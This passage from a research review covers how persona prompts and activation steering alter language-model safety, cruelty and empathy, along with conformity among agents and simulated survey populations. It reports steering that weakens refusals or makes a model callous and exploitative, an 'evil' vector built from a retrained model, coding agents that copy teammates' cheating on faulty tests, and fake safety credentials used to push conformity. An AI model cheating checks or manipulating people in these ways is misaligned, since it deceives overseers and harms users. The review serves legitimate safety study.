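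The evidence on carelessness is stronger from prompts than from steering. In the study by Li and colleagues, low conscientiousness, described in a prompt, was one of the two most harmful single traits on Llama and Gemma, and among the top three or so on the Qwen models. It also did the most damage in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, which used only instructions and so could include GPT-4.1, a large commercial model. The trait lowered safety test scores by 20 to 40 percentage points on GPT-4.1, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick, and also considerably lowered their scores on a test of general knowledge.

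Those losses need careful interpretation because the tests were mostly multiple-choice, and a model playing an extremely careless person may choose wrong answers as part of the act. One test, WMDP, measures knowledge that could help someone make weapons, so it is odd to count a lower score there as a loss of safety. The results on moral judgement are easier to interpret. A persona low in agreeableness and conscientiousness and high in neuroticism lowered scores on questions of everyday morality by 26.4 points for GPT-4.1 and 22.0 points for Llama 3 70B, while general knowledge scores fell by less than 3 points.

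That last figure is puzzling, since the combined persona includes the same low conscientiousness that damaged general knowledge so much when set alone. The researchers don't explain the difference, but they warn that they used a single prompt template and that small changes in wording can have large effects.

Instructing models to be highly extraverted lowered their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness built around common false beliefs. GPT-4.1 lost 4.6 points. Llama 4 lost 6.8 points and Llama 3 lost 9.4, with little change in general knowledge. Extraverted people tend to care about making a good impression, and the researchers suggest that something like sycophancy causes the drop. Instructing GPT-4.1 to be neither high nor low on any trait raised its score by 3.9 points.

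Anxious personas show most clearly how much the effects depend on whether a trait is set by prompting or by steering. Prompting for high neuroticism raised Llama 3.1 8B's unsafe response rate from 3.3 to 31.3 per cent and lowered Llama 3 70B's score on everyday morality by 10.5 points. But steering towards it gave Llama 3.1 8B its lowest unsafe rate of any steered persona, and made Qwen2.5 7B refuse more often than it did without steering. A model told that it is an anxious person plays someone who copes badly under pressure. An anxiety vector may instead make the model warier in general, which would fit the vector's slight alignment with refusal.

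The safety results for steering all come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Even among these models, the results range from a few points on Qwen2.5 7B to nearly eighty on Llama 3.1 8B. They give little basis for predicting how a trait vector would affect the refusals of a leading commercial model. GPT-4.1 was the most sensitive of the models in these studies to an instruction to be careless, but it was fairly robust to the other traits.

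## Raising cruelty and exploitation in Llama 3.3

Safety benchmarks mostly measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so they reveal little about how it would treat people when nobody has asked for harm, such as whether it would take credit for a colleague's work. Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, studied such conduct in Llama 3.3 70B, which is more than twice as large as any model in the steering safety tests above. They strengthened sparse autoencoder features linked to the Dark Triad and report that the model became exploitative and callous, still rated itself as good at reading emotions, and lied no more than before.

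### Five tests and two sets of features

Two of the five tests are standard questionnaires answered on a scale from 1 to 5. The Short Dark Triad has nine statements for each of the three traits. The Affective and Cognitive Measure of Empathy has 36 statements about recognising other people's emotions, caring about them, and taking pleasure in their pain. Psychologists call that pleasure affective dissonance, and the study uses it to measure sadism.

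Berg and Lulla wrote the third test themselves. It describes twelve everyday situations that offer a chance to exploit, deceive, neglect or retaliate against someone, or to show off, and 5 is always the darkest choice. The fourth test has ten moral dilemmas, each in two versions. In one version the harm achieves little (testing cosmetics on animals), and in the other it might prevent something worse (testing an AIDS cure on them). A rating of 4 or 5 counts as endorsing the harm. The last test is a game from economics in which the model sees what two options pay and tells a trusting partner which is better.

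The system prompt told the model to answer with a single digit, so even the "choices" are numerical ratings. The study never shows the steered model in conversation.

To find features, Berg and Lulla gave the model 140 statements from older Dark Triad questionnaires. The model explained its view of each statement twice, once as a manipulative, entitled character and once as a kind, honest one. They then searched for the features whose activity differed most between the two sets of answers. The top three had labels about manipulation and control, disregard for society's expectations, and acting without consequences. When Berg and Lulla repeated the search with fifteen situations of their own, the same feature ranked first, but only two of the top five recurred.

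For comparison, they searched the features' automatic labels for "Machiavellian", "narcissistic" and "threats" and took the best matches. None of these were among the contrast features from the first search.

### Choices and self-description

| Condition | Dark Triad questionnaire | Everyday choices | Endorses harm that achieves little | Endorses harm for a greater good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.56 | 1.38 | 20% | 20% |
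| Contrast features, weak | 2.72 | 1.60 | 18% | 40% |
| Contrast features, strong | 3.31 | 2.15 | 48% | 50% |
| Contrast features, reversed | 2.51 | 1.33 | 40% | 36% |
| Label features, strong | 2.96 | 1.33 | 46% | 56% |
| Persona prompt | 4.66 | 4.83 | 40% | 50% |

Berg and Lulla conclude that label features change only what a model reports about itself, while contrast features also change what it does. The results on everyday choices support this conclusion. The label features raised the questionnaire score by 0.40 but didn't change the choices. A weaker overall effect alone doesn't explain this, because weak steering with the contrast features raised the questionnaire score by only 0.16 but raised the choice score by 0.22.

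A likely reason is that automatic labels describe the text that activates a feature. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that this text is a poor predictor of how well a feature steers, and recommends choosing features by their effect on the model's output. The labels can also be wrong. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026), which used features of the same Llama model, warns that many of the automatic labels are unreliable.

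The results on the dilemmas don't fit the conclusion, however. The label features raised endorsement of harm there about as much as the contrast features did, and Berg and Lulla don't list the dilemmas among the tests on which the two methods differ.

It is also doubtful that the dilemmas measure malice. Reversing the contrast features should have made the model kinder, but it raised the narcissism score and increased endorsement of harm in both versions, to 40 and 36 per cent. As in the study by Li and colleagues, any strong change to the activations might have had a similar effect, and Berg and Lulla ran no control with randomly chosen features either. The percentages also come from very few scenarios. Strong steering changed the model's answer from rejecting harm to endorsing it in only three: exploiting a child, smothering a baby to avoid capture, and hiding something from a partner.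 Its answer never changed in five others, and it already endorsed harm in the remaining two.

A plain persona prompt had far larger effects than steering. A short description of a "deeply Machiavellian person" raised the choice score to 4.83, close to the maximum, whereas the strongest steering raised it to 2.15, still on the decent side of the midpoint. Berg and Lulla suggest that the prompt changed the model's stated identity while steering changed its underlying decisions, partly because the prompted model endorsed pointless harm slightly less often than the steered one (40 against 48 per cent). But that gap is small, and on the everyday choices, which they themselves use to measure behaviour, the prompt moved the model about four and a half times as far as steering did.

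The paper reports an effect size (Cohen's d) of 10.62 for the change in choices. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups. In studies of people, that spread reflects how much individuals differ, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. Here each group is one model answering the same twelve questions five times. The answers hardly varied (standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.09), so dividing the difference of 0.77 by the spread gave 10.62. The effect size for the persona prompt is 106.89.

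Such values mainly show that the model repeats itself. The more important result is the rise of 0.77 on the five-point scale. It may be slightly inflated, because Berg and Lulla chose the number and strength of contrast features by trying several combinations on the same two tests they then reported. They applied the chosen settings to the label features without separate tuning.

### Recognising feelings without sharing them

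Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is recognising what someone feels, from affective empathy, which is being moved by it. People who score high on the Dark Triad tend to have the first without much of the second. This helps them manipulate others, because they can see that someone is lonely or frightened and exploit it with little concern to hold them back. A chatbot that lost both kinds of empathy would probably seem obtuse, and users might leave, but one that lost only affective empathy could still sound perceptive while working against them.

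| Condition | Recognising emotions | Caring about others | Callousness | Enjoying others' suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.92 | 5.00 | 1.77 | 1.25 |
| Contrast features, strong | 3.50 | 4.00 | 3.73 | 2.33 |
| Contrast features, reversed | 4.42 | 5.00 | 2.10 | 1.17 |
| Label features, strong | 3.80 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.93 |
| Persona prompt | 4.27 | 1.83 | 5.00 | 4.42 |

Steering with the contrast features roughly reproduced this profile. Callousness about doubled and enjoyment of suffering rose by more than a point, while recognition of emotions fell by less than half a point. The score for enjoyment of suffering was still below the midpoint, at 2.33, so the steered model tended to reject statements about enjoying other people's pain, though less firmly than before. The model endorsed them only when given the persona prompt.

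The recognition score is also a self-rating. The model stated how well it reads emotions but was not tested on reading them. In their discussion, Berg and Lulla write of an "enhanced understanding" of others' emotions, but the steering that made the model crueller lowered this score. Only the persona prompt and steering in the kind direction raised it.

Replies that models wrote to people seeking support provide better evidence that the two sides of empathy can be separated. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) built vectors for three components of a supportive reply: acknowledging the person's feelings, showing understanding of their situation, and asking questions. In all three small open models they tested, the acknowledging and understanding vectors pointed partly in opposite directions (−0.25 to −0.32, where −1 means exactly opposite). Steering Llama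 3.1 8B towards acknowledging feelings reduced the understanding it expressed by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 2. Steering towards understanding reduced acknowledgement in Llama and Qwen.

These scores come from an automatic classifier. A second model's scores for the same replies also showed the effects on acknowledgement and questions, but little change in understanding. Ha and colleagues also gave the models persona prompts, which changed expressed empathy considerably. Only about 3 per cent of the resulting shift in activations lay along the three vectors, so prompts seem to alter empathy mostly in some other way. Monitoring these vectors alone would be a poor way to detect that a persona had become less empathetic.

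### Whether lying is separate from exploitation

The title *Exploitation Without Deception* refers to the finding that steering made the model more willing to exploit people but no more willing to lie. If this finding holds, a test for dishonesty could miss a model that had become exploitative. Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training may protect truthfulness better than kindness because it concentrates on truthfulness, but they did not test this explanation.

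The economic game adds almost no evidence to the case because the model wasn't following the game, so its answers can't show whether it would cheat. It gave the same answers in every condition, including when the prompt told it to be a manipulator. It also recommended the same option after Berg and Lulla swapped the payoffs, so its message did not depend on who stood to gain. When it could explain its message, it sometimes cited its own advantage even though its payoff was the same either way.

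Two of the everyday situations, letting a colleague take the blame and concealing a car's defect from a buyer, give better evidence. Both stayed at 1.00, the lowest possible score, under every form of steering. The persona prompt raised both scores, although the paper does not mention this. Its average of 4.83 over twelve situations makes a total of 58 points. The other ten situations can supply at most 50 of these, so these two must have scored at least 8 out of 10 between them. Steering therefore failed to raise scores that a prompt could raise.

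Two questions are still a narrow basis for a claim about deception in general, and some of the behaviour that did change looks deceptive too. The steered model's willingness to let a useful misunderstanding persist rose from 2.00 to 3.60, but the paper classifies this as exploitation. One of the three dilemmas on which its responses changed involves hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. The model became more willing to profit from another person's ignorance in some cases but not others, so the result is more mixed than the title implies.

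Berg and Lulla also steered with each contrast feature alone. The feature for acting without consequences had the broadest effect, making the model somewhat more willing to ignore bullying and answer an insult with another. The manipulation feature increased exploitation but not aggression. The feature for disregarding expectations raised the model's existing endorsements of harm to the maximum but didn't lead it to endorse harm in any new dilemmas. Different features seem to encourage different kinds of bad behaviour, at least in this model.

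Together, the three features raised the choice score by 0.77, less than the 0.85 sum of their separate effects (0.19, 0.34 and 0.32). These figures come from the paper's own table, but its text says the combined effect was greater than the sum. That was true in a few situations. Retaliation for a public insult, for example, rose by 1.40 with all three features but by no more than 0.40 with any one of them. In other situations, the features must have duplicated each other's effects, since the overall increase was smaller than the sum.

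### Harmful traits in other open models

Finding features by contrast requires a model that will play a villain long enough to supply examples, which Llama 3.3 did without trouble. To see how much this varies, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to build persona vectors for 53 traits in two smaller open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The traits cover general manner, therapy, primary-school teaching and work as an autonomous agent.

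A trait counts as natural if the unsteered model already scores at least 70 out of 100 for it and steering adds little. A steerable trait starts below 70 and gains at least 10 points. A trait is intractable if its score starts low and steering barely raises it, or if the model refuses to write the examples. This last group includes both traits that a model can't easily express and traits that it has learned to refuse, so "intractable" does not mean "safe".

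Sixteen of nineteen general traits were steerable in Qwen3-8B, including "evil", sycophancy and hallucination, and the other three were natural. In gpt-oss-20b, seven were steerable, seven were natural, four barely changed, and "evil" failed at the first step because the model would not write evil answers. Steering had its largest effects on exaggerated or unwelcome ways of responding, raising impoliteness by 41 points in Qwen3-8B and sycophancy by 33 points in gpt-oss-20b.

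One board-certified psychologist, who had not seen the steering results, judged which of the seventeen therapy traits were desirable. The psychologist marked ten as undesirable, including premature reassurance, excessive validation, treating ordinary distress as illness, and overstepping professional boundaries with intimacy. Neither model showed any of the ten strongly by default, but steering could bring out nearly all of them. Zeng and colleagues report all ten, though their table lists one therapy trait in each model as intractable. Most of the ten are forms of excessive warmth or confidence rather than cruelty. A distressed user might well welcome them, so they are harder to recognise as harmful than the traits Berg and Lulla studied.

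Combining harmful vectors often weakened their effects, so an attacker can't count on making a model worse by adding more of them. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with every pair of the nineteen general traits, and in 40 of the 171 pairs both traits were much weaker than they were alone. These included the pairings of "evil" with anger, sarcasm and sycophancy.

The audit covers only two models and has no control with random vectors. gpt-oss-20b graded all the answers, including its own. The psychologist's labels reflect a single person's judgement.

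### Withholding vectors and features

gpt-oss-20b refused to play an evil character, so Zeng and colleagues used a public copy of the model that someone else had retrained to put completing the task above honesty and consent. That copy readily wrote evil answers, and they built a vector from them. Adding the vector to the original model still raised its average score for evil to as much as 61.6 out of 100.

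The scores varied widely from answer to answer (a standard deviation of 44), partly because the original model sometimes still refused. It writes out its reasoning before it answers, and when it refused, it had written there that it was heading towards harmful content. Training a model to apply its safety rules while it reasons therefore gave some protection even when its activations had been altered.

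Zeng and colleagues decided not to publish the vector, the evil answers used to build it or any step-by-step jailbreak prompts. They say they want to support audits without supplying instructions for harm, and they may share the material with legitimate researchers on request. The decision hinders other researchers little, but it gives limited protection. The retrained copy is public and the method for building vectors is well known, so a capable attacker could make a similar one. Withholding the vector mainly stops people who would use a finished file but not build one.

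The company Goodfire faced the same choice with sparse autoencoder features for Llama 3.3 70B. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) reports that Goodfire removed about 3.5 per cent of the features before release. These included both harmful features and "dead" ones, which never become active, but *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) describes them all as socially harmful. Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crime, which came from the chat logs used in training. Goodfire also monitors the inputs and outputs of its steering service, and lets safety researchers apply for access to the removed features.

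Berg and Lulla don't say which feature set they used, but circumstantial evidence suggests it was Goodfire's. They steered the model through a service from the company AE Studio, where Berg was research director when the project began. McKenzie and colleagues, most of them at AE Studio, used Goodfire's features on the same model. The feature numbers in Berg and Lulla's paper also fit within Goodfire's set, which has 65,536 features according to Fan and colleagues. None of this shows whether Berg and Lulla had the filtered version or the full one.

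If they had the filtered version, the filter left in enough to make the model markedly more callous. This would not be surprising, since a filter aimed at graphic crime has no reason to remove a feature like "acting without consequences". Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, still lists one from Goodfire's released set under the label "control, manipulation, dominance". The label was generated automatically, so strengthening the feature may not have that effect, but the same doubt applies to every feature that a filter keeps or removes by its label. Reliable filtering would require testing how each feature changes the model's behaviour, alone and in combination. Even if the filter were perfect, attackers could still build their own vectors.

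### What attackers and researchers gain

For someone who just wants a cruel chatbot, writing a system prompt is easier and more effective than steering. Anyone who can alter a model's activations can also write its system prompt, and in Berg and Lulla's tests, prompting had a stronger effect than steering on every measure of personality and everyday conduct.

Steering has other advantages for an attacker. It can't be detected by reading the prompt. It can also be mild, and a slightly callous adviser may go unnoticed for longer than an openly cruel one. The gpt-oss-20b result shows that steering can also produce a character the model refuses to play on request. Steering towards traits other than cruelty may be more dangerous, since Li and colleagues broke the refusals of a smaller Llama by steering it towards a kind and orderly persona. Berg and Lulla did not send their steered model any harmful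 requests, so the effect of its dark features on refusal is unknown.

Llama 3.3 70B rarely corrects itself when steered. McKenzie and colleagues steered it towards irrelevant topics, and in 3.8 per cent of its answers it interrupted itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and then improved. An added instruction to get back on track raised this to 14.8 per cent. Those trials didn't involve malice, and Berg and Lulla's results can't show whether the model would ever correct itself after adopting a cruel persona, because a one-digit answer leaves no room to do so.

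Deliberately making a model cruel gives researchers a known fault to study. Biologists breed animals with a known disease for the same reason, and AI researchers have borrowed their term, "model organism". In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026), Lulla, Collins and colleagues produce Dark Triad behaviour by narrow fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised set of examples). They argue that explaining failures such as manipulation and strategic deception requires isolating them under controlled conditions. A safety team can use such a model to test ways of detecting a sadistic persona or steering the model back to the default assistant, and can compare the results with the unaltered original.

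In Berg and Lulla's preliminary trials, steering with only one contrast feature raised the everyday choice score from 1.33 to 1.58, while the Dark Triad questionnaire score went from 2.62 to 2.63. An auditor who relied on the questionnaire would have seen almost no difference between that model and the original. Each figure comes from a single run, so the result needs repeating.

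## Conformity in models and groups of agents

Companies increasingly run language models in groups, as agents that carry out tasks with little human direction and read one another's work. Even a mild trait such as conformity, which means changing one's answer to match a group's, can do harm in these groups. An agent that conforms too readily will repeat the others' mistakes.

### Asch's experiments

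In the early 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch showed people a line and asked which of three others matched its length. The answer was obvious, but everyone else in the room was secretly working for Asch, and on some trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the real participant spoke. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports that participants went along with the group on about 32 per cent of those trials. When a single ally gave the right answer, the figure fell to about 5.5 per cent.

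Psychologists distinguish two reasons people conform, following a 1955 paper by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard. In informational conformity, people take the others' answers as evidence of what is true. In normative conformity, they want to be accepted by the group or avoid conflict, and may privately keep their original view. Researchers use the same terms for models, where the terms describe only which changes to the prompt make a model conform.

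### Conformity and sycophancy

Sycophancy is directed at the user, whereas conformity is directed at other participants, who may never address the model. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, argue that both come from the same mechanism. Across 15 models, those that gave in more often to one insistent user also tended to give in more often to three agreeing agents. The link is moderate, with sycophancy accounting for about 31 per cent of the variation in conformity. In three small open models, both kinds of pressure also moved the activations in roughly the same direction. But both kinds of prompt show the model a wrong answer, and that alone might produce some of the similarity.

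Soffer and colleagues think sycophancy and conformity are separate. Companies train chatbots on people's ratings, which reward pleasing the user but not pleasing another agent. The models in their study also deferred to other AIs more than to people, which a habit of pleasing people can't easily explain. The evidence fits two related tendencies better than one, so a developer who has tested for sycophancy still needs to test for conformity.

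### Experiments on language models

Experiments on models replace the other people in Asch's experiment with lines of text such as "Participant 1: C". *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example from 2024, in which Zhu and colleagues found that models could follow a majority whether or not their first answer was right, and did so more easily when they were unsure. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) varied the size of the majority among six other agents. In one version of the test, Llama 3 70B conformed 69.9 per cent of the time when all six agreed and 32.6 per cent when only three did. In another version, however, Qwen2 72B conformed more often when one of the six disagreed with the rest.

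In October 2026, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested six current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*. They asked each model a hundred times to fill in a blank, such as "the gallery was almost ____ on Saturday afternoon", to learn which words it preferred. They then had it choose between two words, listed with two fillers that it rarely picked. It chose first alone, and then after reading that one, two, five or ten other participants had all chosen whichever of the two words it had picked less often.

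All six models conformed. When both words were ones the model had often written itself, one participant raised the share of answers with the less favoured word by 22 percentage points on average, and ten participants raised it by 49. With ten participants, the rise was smallest for Claude Opus 5.5 (33 points) and largest for Gemini 3.8 Flash (73 points). When ten participants chose a word the model had never written, the rise was 30 points for words that left the sentence's meaning almost unchanged, 24 for words that kept part of it, and zero for words that changed it. Going from five participants to ten made little difference.

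This test is gentler than Asch's because a model that switches from "empty" to "deserted" has not made a mistake. No model moved by more than 2 points towards a word that changed the meaning. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could lead a model far from its first answer through a series of small, plausible steps. This attack is worth worrying about, but they did not test it.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found almost no conformity in Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B or gpt-oss-120b on simple perceptual questions closer to Asch's. Naming the experiment in the prompt made no difference to the Llama models, but it made gpt-oss-120b conform. Presumably, that model had learned from its training data how Asch's participants behaved and imitated them when it recognised the experiment.

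Soffer and colleagues ran a larger test in September 2026, with twelve open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and nine kinds of task. Seven scripted participants gave the same wrong answer, and the researchers counted only questions that the model had answered correctly on its own. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3 per cent of the time on average, and each model conformed most on the tasks it found hardest.

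On a text version of Asch's line task, with lines made of equals signs, five of the twelve models conformed more than Asch's participants did. All five had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Soffer and colleagues tested only five models that small, so one of them must be Llama 3.1 8B, which hardly conformed in the other study. Small models were bad at this task even when alone, and a guess among three lines is right a third of the time, so some of their correct first answers were probably lucky. Their high conformity rates may therefore reflect uncertainty more than group pressure.

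An ally who gave the right answer had reduced conformity in people, but did not do so on average in the models. Their average conformity was 14.1 per cent with one ally, about the same as with none. The four largest models conformed slightly less with an ally, but five small and medium-sized ones conformed more. Without step-by-step reasoning, the small and medium models mostly abandoned the wrong answer only as its supporters lost their majority.

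Group labels had a clearer effect. Soffer and colleagues told each model that it belonged to one of two groups and labelled every participant with its group. The groups were AIs and humans in one version, two model families in another, and an arbitrary Group Blue and Group Green in a third. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer, averaged over the three versions.

| Who gives the wrong answer | No ally | Ally from the model's own group | Ally from the other group |
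|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

A correct answer from a human made the models more likely to agree with other AIs' wrong answer. The models agreed 17.4 per cent of the time when seven AIs were wrong, and 20.0 per cent of the time when a human replaced one of the seven and answered correctly. The increase is small, but it is the opposite of what anyone relying on a human reviewer to correct a group of agents would want. Asking the models to reason before answering halved conformity to 6.7 per cent when the other participants were unlabelled, and removed most of the effects of group membership.

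These questions all have right answers, so a model may conform only because seven matching answers look like good evidence. Bito and colleagues removed that reason by having six models vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. They told each model that it preferred one fruit and that several colleagues preferred the other. Four models voted with the colleagues more often when the ballot was public than when it was secret. GPT-5.1 did so only when also told that the vote would count in a performance review, or that the model would keep working with the same colleagues. Llama 3.1 70B always voted with the colleagues once the ballot was public, and Llama 3.1 8B never did.

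For comparison, the researchers gave the models a reason for informational conformity by telling them that the colleagues had seen the room's wall colour and lighting. Five of the six models then conformed more. Since a performance review has no real consequences for a model, the response to public voting is best understood as emulation of how people behave at work.

Bito and colleagues also compared the two kinds of conformity inside Llama 3.1 70B. They altered one sentence in the prompt to make the ballot public and another to make the colleagues in the scenario informed, and measured how each edit changed the activations. Up to about the 25th layer, the two changes pointed in partly opposite directions. They became much more alike in the last five layers, where the model settles on its output. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of conformity have different mechanisms. However,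 activations in the early layers would differ between the two edits whether or not the model conformed, because the sentences themselves are different.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) measured how strongly the premise of an agent's original answer remained in its activations after the agent gave way to a majority. In a Llama model that gave way 90 per cent of the time, the premise was only 6 per cent as strong as in agents whose peers had agreed with them. In Qwen3.5 4B, which gave way 8 per cent of the time, the premise was stronger than in agents whose peers had agreed. Two models with rates in between did not fit the pattern, and the researchers call the result an observation rather than a finding.

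Agents that hide their dissent can mislead the group about what its members think. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 80 per cent of the agents in a discussion privately opposed a view that seemed to have support. Three of the eight models tested, from the DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Kimi families, conformed more than 83 per cent of the time, even when not told to fit in. When asked later in private how many others opposed the view, the agents underestimated the share by 14 to 38 percentage points.

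### Errors in both directions

Suppose five agents vote on a question that each gets right 80 per cent of the time. If they answer independently, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them are, which happens 5.8 per cent of the time. If four of them copy whoever answers first, the group is wrong whenever that agent is, or 20 per cent of the time, and the vote is unanimous whether the answer is right or wrong. Suppose an attacker makes the first agent always give the wrong answer. The other four will outvote it 82 per cent of the time if they answer independently, and never if they copy it.

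Agents that refuse to change their answers can also make a group less accurate. If five agents independently answer a harder question, each with a 20 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right only 5.8 per cent of the time. If every agent could recognise the right answer on seeing it, the group would be right whenever at least one agent found it, which is 67 per cent of the time.

Real models fall well short of that ideal. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answer 2,500 questions, then showed them six simulated answers and asked again. When the six were split between right and wrong, the models abandoned 15.6 per cent of their correct answers. When all six agreed on a wrong answer, they abandoned 62.9 per cent. Six right answers had a much smaller effect, raising the share of mistakes that the models corrected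 from 32.7 to 51.5 per cent.

Part of this gap must come from the questions, since those a model first gets wrong are harder on average. The simulated participants also gave no reasons for their answers, and reasons might have helped a model see why its own was wrong. Even so, the drift towards shared errors is worrying. When all six participants agreed on a wrong answer, models switched to it in 56.8 per cent of the cases where their first answer was also wrong. Agents that start with different mistakes can thus end up with the same one, which looks like a consensus.

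Two models also failed in opposite ways that the averages don't show. Qwen2.5 7B accepted almost any answer, adopting a wrong one in 95.5 per cent of cases where it had been right and a right one in 98.2 per cent of cases where it had been wrong. Gemma 2 9B gave up 18.4 per cent of its correct answers but accepted only 5.0 per cent of valid corrections.

### Setting conformity like a dial

A developer might try to reduce conformity with an assertive persona or an instruction to reflect before answering. Bito and colleagues note that strengthening the persona and adding reflection both appeared to reduce conformity in tests by Weng and colleagues. But a lower conformity rate doesn't show whether the model has become more discerning or merely more stubborn.

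*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) compared six methods by how often a model kept a correct answer when its peers were wrong, and how often it accepted a correct answer after making a mistake. All six fell on one downward-sloping line, so the more a method helped the model resist wrong answers, the less often the model accepted valid corrections. The researchers explain that the model has only its own answer and the group's to go on, so an instruction can make it favour one or the other but can't help it tell which is right.

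Qu and colleagues found the same trade-off. When all six participants were wrong, reflection reduced the share of correct answers that models abandoned, from 63.9 to 41.2 per cent. But when all six were right, it also reduced the share of mistakes that models corrected, from 52.7 to 33.4 per cent. Reflection mostly made models return to their first answer. Step-by-step reasoning protected correct answers somewhat better but also made models less likely to correct mistakes, perhaps because their earlier reasoning stayed in the conversation and they continued from it. Reasoning halved conformity in the tests by Soffer and colleagues, but it may also have made models less likely to correct mistakes. Those tests could not show this because the majority was always wrong.

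Conformity can therefore be adjusted, but only crudely. Big Five scores are little help in choosing a setting, because Kocielnik and colleagues found that they predicted behaviour poorly. Details of the situation have larger effects. Soffer and colleagues found that telling a model that it and the mistaken majority were all "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited" raised conformity from 13.3 to 23.5 per cent. When a participant without the credential then gave the right answer, conformity rose to 35.8 per cent. An attacker would only need to claim the credential, because the model has no way to check it.

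Very few studies have steered conformity through activations. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) steered Llama 3 8B with a vector built from disagreeing and agreeing answers. The effect was largest at layer 8 and almost absent at layer 24. However, this vector targets agreement with a user, and the results of Soffer and colleagues give reason to doubt that it would transfer to agreement with peers.

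Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let three models talk freely for hundreds of rounds and found that the conversations stayed within a narrow range of ideas. Steering the models against sycophancy did not reliably widen the range, and neither did any of twelve other remedies. A single model responding to its own text narrowed in a similar way, so conformity can't be the whole cause.

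None of these studies directly steers a model towards or away from its peers' answers. Zhang and Chen's shared direction is an obvious candidate to test, but Bito and colleagues' measurements suggest that one vector might not cover both kinds of conformity. A vector that simply made a model favour its own answer would probably have the same trade-off as an instruction.

### Agents that copy a teammate's cheating

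Agents can also pick up misconduct from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the exact answer the test expected. Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

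Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code that showed which submissions the system had accepted. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat.

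Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw these cheats in the record still cheated.

Only part of this is conformity in Asch's sense, because the agents were not following a majority. When one of six teammates had cheated, the other five had been honest and the record had no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated. Seeing six honest teammates fail the test raised cheating from 0 to 14 per cent, the opposite of what conformity would predict.

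Vaid offers two further explanations. First, agents treat the system's acceptance of code as permission to cheat. Lone agents who had only read that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. Second, the record shows agents how to cheat, since it contains working code that passes a test honest code can't. An anonymous snippet of a cheat raised cheating among lone agents from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and attributing the snippet to a teammate whose work the system had accepted made no difference.

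There is still some sign of social influence. All 84 agents copied a cheat when the record attributed it to a teammate, compared with 72 of 84 when it attributed the same cheat to their own earlier attempt. The agents seem to have copied the cheat mainly because it worked and appeared to be allowed, and to a lesser extent out of conformity.

Cheating spread from agent to agent in networks built by Vaid. Each network had 256 agents, and each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. No agent in the networks cheated on the second problem they were given. In a separate experiment, however, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started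 with an empty record.

Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. In small teams, after a chat message named the faulty test and the rule, the cheating rate was 20 per cent if the record had not labelled the cheat as accepted and 82 per cent if it had. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before code is accepted.

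## Simulated populations

Social scientists also use groups of agents in place of people, having many copies of a model answer a survey or take part in an experiment. Companies test products, advertising and chatbots on such copies before customers see them. This is faster and cheaper than recruiting people and raises fewer privacy concerns, but the results are useful only if the copies behave like the people they replace.

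Each copy usually gets its persona from a written profile. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen et al., 2025) gives the example of a 27-year-old data analyst in Manhattan who earns $185,000. He is liberal and atheist, scores 4.5 for conscientiousness and 2.5 for neuroticism, plays basketball, practises Mandarin and taps his feet when concentrating. The researcher prompts the model with the profile and a question to answer as this person would, then repeats the process with the next profile. Adding up the answers gives a simulated poll.

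### Forty agents and a gamble

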